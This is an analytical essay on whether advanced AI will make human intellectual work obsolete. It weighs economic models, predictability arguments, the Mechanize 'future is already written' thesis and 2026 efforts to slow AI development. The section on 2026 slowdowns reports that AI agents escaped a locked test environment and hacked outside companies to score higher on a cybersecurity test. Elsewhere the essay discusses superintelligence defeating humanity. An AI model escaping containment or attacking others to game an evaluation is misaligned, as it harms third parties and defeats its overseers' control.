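# Will advanced AI make human intellectual work obsolete, and what can be predicted about the outcome?

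## What the forecast is about and where AI stands

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to eventually take over all intellectual work, so that the economy no longer needs people for any of it. Intellectual work produces a text, a design, a piece of knowledge or a decision, and includes most of what translators, tax advisers, programmers and scientists do. These forecasters also think that anyone can know this now, without knowing when it will happen, which company or country will build the machines, or what technique will work. Their claim is about the end state, meaning the lasting condition of the economy and society after AI can do all the intellectual work people do, and not about the transition to it.

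Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a very bold version of the claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they expect machines to take over virtually every job because a machine that replaces a worker will outcompete a tool that only helps one. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where people can put up barriers that delay the water but it still reaches the valley floor. They also argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, which would make much of the path to full automation predictable too. The forecast doesn't depend on this further claim, since a reader can reject it and still think the outcome is fixed. Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that their thesis is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always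 say that a technology nobody built cannot have mattered much.

How soon any of this happens is a separate question. The philosopher Harvey Lederman dreads a world in which machines do all work, including mathematics. He writes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that the core of this dread does not depend on whether that world arrives in two years, twenty or two hundred.

### AGI, superintelligence and compute

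Most versions of the forecast start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all the cognitive work people do. The economists Korinek and Suh (2024) use almost exactly this definition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, but other writers define the term differently, which changes the forecast. OpenAI has described AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which *Keep the Future Human* (2023) cites as evidence that AI companies are seeking a direct replacement for workers. Under OpenAI's definition, people might still do some of this work better. Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* rules that out by defining AGI as machines that perform every economically useful task more productively than people.

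In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo counts AGI as achieved once machines could do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing capacity. This definition is less demanding in one respect, because the machines need not do the work cheaply. It may still make sense to leave some of the work to people.

Superintelligence goes further than any of these and means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast doesn't require superintelligence, because in Restrepo's model the economy stops depending on people once it has AGI and a growing supply of computing capacity.

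Compute is the number of operations per second that the available machines can perform. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for the economy's computers as of early 2023. Taken at face value, those numbers put the machines of that time on a par with between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, against roughly eight billion human ones. The comparison is loose, since the brain estimates alone differ by a factor of a hundred. Compute is also useless without a method for turning it into useful work. AGI is that method, but running it takes compute, so a society could have AGI for years and still be short of the compute to use it.

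### Three senses of "obsolete"

People are outperformed when AI does a piece of work better than they do. They are uncompetitive when employers will pay them little or nothing to do it, and unneeded when output would barely change if they stopped doing it. The example of a tax adviser, with invented figures, shows why these can happen separately.

Suppose software prepares better tax returns than any adviser but uses $600 of compute on a complicated return, for which the adviser charges $300. Many clients will accept the slightly worse return, so the adviser still makes a living. Similarly, Susskind notes that some robots fold laundry more productively than people, but that it makes economic sense to employ a human cleaner, who costs far less. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that regulations also shield a significant number of jobs from AI, even where AI may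 do them better. For example, a rule that only a licensed human may prepare a tax return would keep the adviser in business however cheap the software became.

Now suppose the software's cost falls to $3 and it does everything except one ten-minute conversation with the client, which still requires a person. The country has twenty times as many advisers as those conversations require. With no better work available, they undercut one another, and the fee falls towards zero. The adviser's marginal product, which is the output one more worker adds, has collapsed. In a competitive market that is also what an employer will pay, so advisers have become uncompetitive. They are still essential as a group, because no returns would go out if they all stopped working at once.

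Tax advisers become unneeded once the software can hold the conversation too. All of them could retire and the tax returns would still get done. But their pay need not fall to zero. In Restrepo's model, a person who does a job frees the compute a machine would have used for it, and earns the value of that compute. The wage is A × α, where α is the amount of compute a machine needs to replicate the person's work and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. For the tax adviser that comes to $3 a return. For someone whose work takes an enormous amount of compute to replicate, it could be a good salary. People can therefore be unneeded but still competitive, and the reverse is also possible. This is how Restrepo can write both that AGI does not make human skills obsolete and that nobody would miss us if we stopped working.

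*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) directly disputes Restrepo's claim that people won't be missed, arguing that growth is limited by the cost of having humans verify what machines produce. If that is right, someone will still have to check the tax returns, and cheaper software will make that checking more valuable. The argument assumes that machines won't become trustworthy checkers themselves, but people who believe the forecast expect that they will.

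All three senses concern what people contribute to output, but work also gives people other things. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) includes identity, status, social connection and bargaining power among these, and distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing valued human roles. For example, an adviser might stay respected in the town after nobody needs them for tax returns, or might lose that respect while still earning a wage.

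### Christiano's three impacts

In August 2014 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later became a leading researcher on AI safety, published a short list of what human-level AI would change. He gave such AI a better than one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime. Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, named these effects and thought there was a large gap between them and whatever came fourth:

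- Growth accelerates, probably at least tenfold, until resources run seriously short. Four years might then bring more change than the previous two hundred.
- Human wages fall, probably very far. Most people do not work, and those who do mostly provide services that other people want from a human.
- Human values stop being the only thing that shapes the future. Machines that make decisions may push society towards ends that no person holds.

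He was most confident about wages. Once machines can do everything as well as a person can, keeping them out of the economy would take a lot of coordination and make society much poorer, so he did not expect anyone to manage it. He granted that automation had not displaced people so far, but took this as evidence only about the near term. Horses and carriages also complemented each other for a long time before engines replaced the horses. He also called faster growth relatively likely, and he expected both changes to be good for people on balance, provided people own some of the machines.

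He flagged the point about values as the most speculative of the three. He also thought the outcome it describes was probably bad, the easiest to prevent by agreement, and the most important in the long run. His example was PepsiCo, which serves human interests today because humans own it, run it and write the laws it obeys. If machines did the managing and investing, a firm like that might come to control a large share of the world's resources in pursuit of something no human finds worthwhile.

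Christiano's wage forecast is conditional. It describes what will have happened by the time AI can do everything people can do, and he said outright that it was not a prediction about the near future. He called the claim less interesting for that reason and knew of few serious objections to it. "Everything" includes plumbing and nursing as well as intellectual work. If AI took over intellectual work before robots could do manual work, people might still earn money from manual work, and the wage forecast would not follow. Not everyone agrees that the condition will be met in the form he had in mind. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk based on the "AI as Normal Technology" view, takes seriously the possibility that AI will amplify what people can do instead of replacing them.

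Even with the condition met, economists no longer agree that wages must fall. They distinguish wages from the labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers. Suppose AI raises an economy's income from 100 to 1,000 and its wages from 60 to 90. Workers earn 50% more, but the labour share drops from 60% to 9%. Similarly, in Restrepo's model the labour share shrinks towards zero but the average wage ends up higher than before AGI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Susskind also expects some paid tasks to remain for people, though he warns that the pay may be too low to live on. The prediction Christiano ranked as safest is therefore in some doubt, at least as he worded it, and it may be safer to predict a falling labour share.

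### AI in December 2026

AI does not yet meet Christiano's condition, but it is far closer than it was in 2014. AI agents, programs that work through many steps towards a goal with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measure of how long a task AI can handle (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant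 model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best models now complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

METR's standard measure is the length of software task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time, so it does not show what a model can do reliably. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Anthropic reports that its models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to ninety-minute tasks a year later, and to twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The second increase is more impressive than the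 first, although the multiple is smaller, because much of the first fell within the range where difficulty barely changes, while the second was entirely above it.

AI remains weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In AI laboratories, too, models outperform researchers at only part of the job. In one test at Anthropic, a model made a piece of training code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But people still choose which problems are worth that effort, so they remain competitive and needed. Anthropic's own September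 figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that AI models' judgment is improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers, but the rise over five months is stronger evidence that the models' judgment improved.

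## Why an outcome might be predictable when the path to it is not

Nobody can work out from such results when AI will take over the rest of intellectual work, or whose system will do it, but the forecast that it will happen doesn't depend on either. Everyone predicts some outcomes without knowing the steps that lead to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a traveller (Bostrom, 2009, *The Future of Humanity*). It may be hard to guess where she will be an hour after setting out, but easy to guess that she will be at her destination after five hours.

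The traveller is predictable because she is trying to get somewhere. An ice cube in hot water has no goal, but we can predict that it will melt because almost every way its molecules could move ends in liquid water. Arguments about the end state of AI use both kinds of prediction, and each kind needs its own evidence. The first requires knowing what somebody wants, and the second requires a reason to think that nearly all paths lead to the same outcome.

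### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use it on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They say that someone playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

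A person who could predict Stockfish's move in every position could play those moves and be as strong as Stockfish, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident of the result it will reach. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who found that he couldn't write a story about a mind much greater than his own.

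A spectator can be confident about the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose the chess engine Stockfish has twenty legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each a 5% chance. If a player who picks moves at random takes Stockfish's place, her forecast of the next move stays the same, but she now expects that player to lose. A strange move from the random player is probably a blunder, while a strange move from Stockfish is probably better than any she had seen. With unlimited computing power, she could work out the whole game from the rules, and she would no longer be more certain about the result than about the moves.

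Predicting the outcome takes more than knowing that an agent is skilled. We also need to know its goal. Stockfish's programmers built it to win, but if they had built an equally strong program to lose, a spectator who knew only its strength would predict the wrong result. The agent must also be stronger than its opposition. When two copies of Stockfish play each other, both are highly skilled and built to win, so nobody can predict which one will. An economy full of capable AI systems with different owners may resemble that game more than a match between Stockfish and a human. Finally, the result must depend on skill, unlike the result of a lottery.

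Even when all of this holds, the prediction covers only what the agent is steering towards. Stockfish will win, but nobody knows how many pawns will be left on the board, because Stockfish keeps or captures pawns only when that helps it win.

For intellectual work, this supports a fairly narrow claim. If people give a hard tax case to software that is much better than any adviser and works toward what they ask for, they can expect a better tax return without foreseeing any step of its reasoning. The same goes for kinds of work that nobody has thought of yet. But the argument assumes that the software is much better than any adviser, and the forecast still has to establish whether AI will get that good at everything. We also can't predict from this argument whether advisers will still have an income, unless somebody is aiming for a particular result.

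### Easy calls and what they assume about goals

The ice cube example comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who titled their book's introduction "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". They also give the example of a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers a buyer will pick or which will come up, and because of this uncertainty, we can confidently predict that the ticket will lose. They think good forecasting consists of finding questions that are easy to answer, like this one, and leaving the hard ones alone.

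In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for everything they call an easy call. The list includes the claims that artificial minds will exceed human minds, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, that it will not dutifully serve the people who made it, and that it will repurpose the Earth and leave no survivors. The first two claims are about what AI will be able to do, but the last two also depend on what it will want, which Yudkowsky and Soares insist nobody can foresee. They compare the goals of a trained AI to the human taste for ice cream, which no observer of our ancestors would have predicted.

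They can make the last two predictions anyway because they think nearly every goal an AI might end up with would lead it to use the Earth in a way that leaves no room for people. They are now reasoning as they did about the ice cube rather than Stockfish, since the claim covers the whole range of possible goals. It fails if developers can reliably choose from the small part of that range that is good for people. Bostrom once assumed they could, in a comment on Vinge's work. He suggested that, since people will create the superintelligence, a forecaster could predict the world afterwards by finding out what its creators value. Both arguments rest on a very capable agent achieving its goals, but they lead to completely different predictions.

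Quirk accepts the two calls about capability but is less persuaded by the two about goals. He also thinks the comparison with physics suggests more certainty than the argument supports. A reviewer at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly objects that the book leaves open how hard it is to give AI the intended goals. I think goals are the right thing to be unsure about, since people who disagree about everything else in the book can still agree on the calls about capability. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that easy calls sometimes fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived the destruction of her airliner in 1972.

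### What a proof of unpredictability rules out

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals. He reasons by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
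2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This applies the argument about Stockfish's moves to every field. It depends heavily on the word "consistently", because many individual decisions are easy to predict. A superintelligence that plays noughts and crosses to win will play as a careful child does, since people already know the best moves. Yampolskiy rules out only a person who could correctly predict every decision in every field.

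He says he doesn't rule out predicting results. Deep Blue's developers did not know which moves their program would make against the world chess champion, but they knew it would try to win. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to learn the exact state at a later step is to run every step before it. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale pattern of some such systems with a simpler rule that ignores the details.

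So Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky agree that a smarter player's moves can't be predicted, and Yampolskiy's proof doesn't rule out predicting the winner. The proof does make one common objection to the forecast look weaker. Critics sometimes ask exactly how AI would come to do a scientist's whole job, but if the AI is to be better than the scientist, nobody should expect to know. Still, the proof doesn't support any particular outcome. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people know the system's goal only vaguely, as in "make the world better", and that most ways to reach a desirable state have bad side effects. He concludes that AI can never be completely safe.

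### Capabilities that arrive by one route or another

Nobody steers technology as a whole, so we can't predict where it will end up from anyone's goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider it easy to predict that when something looks possible under the laws of physics, someone will eventually do it. Bostrom had already made a more careful version of this claim, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

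Bostrom argues that neglecting a capability only postpones it. Researchers may reach it indirectly, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. Suppose no company ever tries to automate accounting. The models that companies build for law, programming and customer service might still get good enough that three people could automate accounting in a month. Funding decisions would then affect only when the capability arrives.

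Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or people might never develop something they could, even though research continues everywhere else. The conjecture also depends on research continuing, and it might not. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. If the Soviet Union had retaliated, research could have stopped in much of the world.

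In a shorter chapter of the same title and year, Bostrom asks anyone who doubts that a technology will ever exist whether they doubt that people can build it or only question how long it will take. Many arguments against the forecast are about timing. Someone who finds the idea of AI scientists within fifty years absurd may have no objection to them within two hundred years, or ten thousand.

The conjecture is not enough to support the forecast because, as Bostrom writes, obtaining a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. If he is right about capabilities, and if AI that does all intellectual work is possible, then someone will be able to build it, but people might still keep doing the work themselves. Predicting that they will stop also requires an argument about incentives, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil supply.

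### The argument that the future is already written

Barnett and colleagues think that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation. Bostrom claims much less. He allows that a rerun of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions.

Barnett and colleagues observe that inventions depend on earlier inventions, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. They argue that once the earlier ones exist, the next comes quickly and often more than once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the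 compute needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

Hall and Héroult's independent invention of the same process is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have cheap aluminium. But both men had learned the same chemistry and could sell to the same industries, so the coincidence can't show what a society with different science or different customers would have invented.

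Barnett and colleagues conclude from similarities between societies that had no contact with each other that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids around public plazas, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

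Drago replies with the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had a paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago doesn't accept it, because people can push handcarts and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that the Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

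These cases are strong evidence against the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order, but they count less against a forecast about the end state. Mexico has wheels now because Europeans brought them. Drago correctly objects that this is diffusion, not invention, but diffusion is enough for the forecast. Only one company has to work out how to build AI that does all intellectual work, provided others can then copy or buy it. The Aztecs are weaker evidence than either side suggests, since today's AI companies read one another's papers and hire one another's staff.

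The third step concerns bans. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and within five years the policy had collapsed as the software spread over the internet. In each case, however, a government was trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed, so these cases are weak evidence about whether governments could stop people from building something for the first time. Encryption software is also unusually hard to contain because anyone can copy it for free, while training a leading AI model takes a very large data centre. If the cost of training falls far enough, AI will become harder to contain too.

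The last step is their reason for thinking that machines will replace workers and not just assist them. In their example, a better vacuum cleaner helps a human cleaner, but every room still needs a human in it. A robot that does the whole job removes that limit, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They apply the same reasoning to other jobs, and add that any country that refuses the technology will quickly fall behind. This step connects what machines can do to how they will be used, and it depends entirely on the premise that a machine can in principle do any task, which they state without much argument.

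### Nuclear power and human cloning

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country has allowed human cloning to go ahead. Barnett and colleagues discuss both cases, which seem to show that people can reject a technology. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since these have no close substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible.

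Drago notices that they began by claiming that technologies in general appear almost as soon as they become possible, but ended by claiming this only of technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. He is right, but the narrower claim is more plausible, and it is all their argument needs if AI is one of those technologies.

Whether it does depends on what people could use instead. By the paper's own reasoning, a society can refuse nuclear power because coal is nearly as good. So a society could refuse full automation if human workers with AI tools were nearly as good, and Drago thinks they could be for a long time. He proposes AI that learns one person's knowledge and judgment and is controlled by that person, along with powerful systems for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His model is renewable energy, which could not compete with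 fossil fuels until governments and investors paid for it to improve. Technologies get cheaper as companies produce more of them, so early support for tools that assist people might make those tools the cheaper choice later.

The comparison with solar panels is weak in one respect. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, and nothing in a solar panel stops it from getting cheaper than coal. But a human worker with AI tools still needs sleep and a salary, and can attend to only so much at once. As the tools improve, the person becomes the slower and more expensive part of the pair, unless she contributes something the machine can't. Drago partly concedes this when he writes that his plan could help people even if assisted workers do not stay competitive at every task forever. He argues convincingly that people can choose what arrives first, but less convincingly that they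 can choose the final outcome.

He also finds it suspicious that Mechanize is hiring. If full automation is inevitable, why does anyone need to work on it? But Barnett and colleagues hold that people can bring the outcome forward and can't avert it, and someone who believes that has a perfectly good reason to recruit engineers. (Whether anyone should want to bring it forward is another matter.)

Another objection is that no one can be so certain of the outcome. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) predates the Mechanize essay but describes its type. They distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from people who think it probably will. Vinge belonged to the first group. They report that as early as 1983 he was surer that the upheaval would come than of the technical process that would bring it about. They argue that such certainty requires being certain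 that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that history will go on working roughly as it has, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Someone who gives each of these a 90% chance and treats them as independent should give all three together only a 73% chance.

Their list is too demanding for a forecast that names no date. Exponential progress matters to someone who expects AGI by 2030, but slow progress would be enough to reach the end state, as long as it didn't stop short. It could stop short, since Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so each new discovery takes more effort than the last. If that continued and AI did not offset it by doing research itself, Bostrom's conjecture could fail because some capabilities would always be too difficult to develop.

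Their other point is harder to answer. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that expects its rivals to build AGI whatever happens has a strong reason to build it first. The prediction is then partly causing the outcome, and people who stopped believing it might act differently. The prediction could still be right, but this makes the "economic incentives" in the Mechanize essay less fixed than the physical constraints listed with them.

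### Can "delayed" and "prevented" be told apart?

The Mechanize argument depends on a difference between delaying a technology and preventing it. But at any given moment the two look the same, because the technology doesn't exist in either case. Each year that passes without human cloning, someone who believes the thesis can say "not yet". This is the core of Drago's complaint that the thesis is unfalsifiable, and it is a fair objection to the evidence from cloning. If one generation is too short to count against the thesis, Mechanize should say how many generations would count.

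Whether a ban delays an outcome or prevents it depends on how the ban's yearly chance of failing changes over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that this chance stays at 2%. The ban then has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years, a 13% chance of lasting a century and less than a 2% chance of lasting two centuries. It will almost certainly fail in the end, so it only delays the outcome. If the chance instead starts at 2% and halves every ten years, the ban has about a 67% chance of lasting forever. A ban that has held so far could be either kind, and the way to tell is to check whether breaking it is getting easier or harder.

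There are reasons to expect a ban on AI to become easier to break. Compute becomes cheaper and methods become more efficient, so each year more groups could break it. The reward for doing so also grows if the machines they could build would be more useful. Bostrom also points to competition between societies. In the past, he writes, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. The one exception he names is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt. So prevention is possible in his account, but it requires something like a permanent world authority, or an agreement that works like one.

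The distinction between delaying a technology and preventing it may not matter to people alive today, since a ban that lasts two hundred years is as good as permanent to them. A delay can also change the outcome. Bostrom thinks the consequences of a capability may depend on which technologies arrived before it and on the laws in force when it comes. If researchers spent an extra twenty years learning to control AI, it might still arrive but behave differently.

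### The attempts to slow AI down in 2026

Until 2026 this discussion was mostly about printing presses and nuclear reactors. Then the people building AI began to ask for limits on it.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures,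 including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers wanted to be able to slow down if necessary but did not ask for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and added that "progress will still seem fast". The four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

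On 30 November Amodei followed this with proposals for a law. They include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block a training run or a release, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

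Anthropic delayed despite competition, and its share price rose by about 8% in early trading that day. This counts against the theory that competition makes restraint impossible. According to that theory, each company will press on whatever the others do, because it can overtake rivals that slow down and would fall behind those that don't if it stopped. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. But he doesn't trust the companies to regulate themselves, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

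The delays are also very short. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent figures suggest, then a six-week delay makes that length smaller than it would otherwise be by a factor of about 1.3, and a 90-day delay by a factor of about 1.8. The proposed wait would apply repeatedly, so it could add up, but developers could keep working with their older models in the meantime. These delays would postpone the year in which AI does all intellectual work, but they wouldn't prevent it.

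OpenAI's proposal comes closest to a cap on AI capability. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued on the same day for shared limits on how smart superintelligence may get relative to humans, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But these limits would still let machines surpass people, so machines could outperform people at everything even if every country enforced the limits.

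Amodei wants a law because he considers it "the only way to ensure universal compliance". A law passed by Congress binds American companies, so much also depends on what China does. President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). He and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), he gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should always remain under human control. The two governments had not got this far before, but they are still a long way from an agreement that either could verify.

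The events of 2026 should make us somewhat more confident that people can slow AI down on purpose. They provide almost no evidence that people will prevent it, since almost nobody with the power to do so has proposed that.

### A test for claims about the end state

Suppose, then, that AI eventually can do all the intellectual work people do. Many things about the world at that point will depend on how it got there. A feature of the end state is a robust property if it stays the same when the route changes, and there are six changes worth trying:

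| What changes | For example |
| --- | --- |
| The builder | A Chinese state laboratory gets there first, and not an American company |
| The date | 2029 or 2129 |
| The speed | The last stage takes six months or forty years |
| The technique | Something other than today's language models |
| The law | Governments tax AI heavily, or reserve some jobs for people |
| The makers' intentions | The systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them |

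The fifth row covers laws about how people use such AI. The forecast assumes that someone builds it, so it would not apply if a law permanently stopped anyone from doing so.

The tax adviser example shows how the test works. The claim that machines could prepare tax returns better than any person does not depend on who builds the machines or when. Nor does it depend on whether the law allows only licensed humans to prepare returns, because the machines would still be better at it. The claim that nobody pays human advisers would be false under such a law. The claim that advisers live comfortably on a share of the machines' profits also depends on the law, as well as on the last row, because there may be no profits to share if the systems pursue goals of their own.

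## The argument that AI will surpass people in all intellectual work

The tax example takes for granted that AI will get good enough to do the adviser's work. The argument that it will get that good at all intellectual work has four premises:

1. Thinking is a physical process, and a machine can match what it achieves.
2. Human ability is not the ceiling. Machines can run faster than brains, and people can copy them, run many at once and give each copy what the others have learned.
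3. People keep developing AI.
4. Whatever people still do better than AI becomes the next target.

If all four premises hold, AI will eventually do every piece of intellectual work better than people. None of the premises depends on who builds the AI, when, or with what technique, so the conclusion would hold regardless of those details as long as development continues. But the premises support this conclusion much better for some kinds of work than for others.

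### Brains as proof that it can be done

The best reason to think a machine can do what a brain does is that brains are physical objects too. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and evolved without any engineering. If neurons obey the laws of physics, a large enough computer could in principle calculate what they do and produce the same output. Hardly anyone expects engineers to build AI this way, but the possibility means that no intellectual task people can do is physically impossible for a machine. The premise is only about results, so software that prepares a tax return correctly has matched a human adviser at that task, whether or not it experiences anything.

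Some people reject even this. The mathematician Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that mathematical insight depends on physics that no computer can simulate. His view is harder to defend now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

A more practical objection is that people have tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced tax adviser may sense that a client is leaving something out but be unable to say how she knows, so no programmer can write her rule into software. This was a serious problem when programmers wrote all the rules by hand, but today's AI learns from examples. It recognises faces even though nobody can explain how people do it.

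But somebody has to record the examples, and nobody records most of what a doctor notices at a bedside. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who gave the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, lists tacit knowledge in medicine and law among the barriers to using AI. He expects people to remove these barriers gradually over a couple of decades, so even on his account tacit knowledge delays the use of AI rather than permanently limiting it.

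AI may also need less judgment from experience than people do. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he used to think AI would struggle to forecast world events because it lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. He now thinks that forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI has time to do one. (He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, though a year earlier he wrote that AI couldn't compete.) If he is right, AI can match human forecasters without having that sense.

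### Why AI would not stop at the human level

The argument that AI will surpass human ability goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

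Good gives a reason to think AI would keep improving if it surpassed everyone, but he doesn't show that it will get that far. The main objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine to surpass everyone designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. However many machines follow, none will be more than about 21% better than the first.

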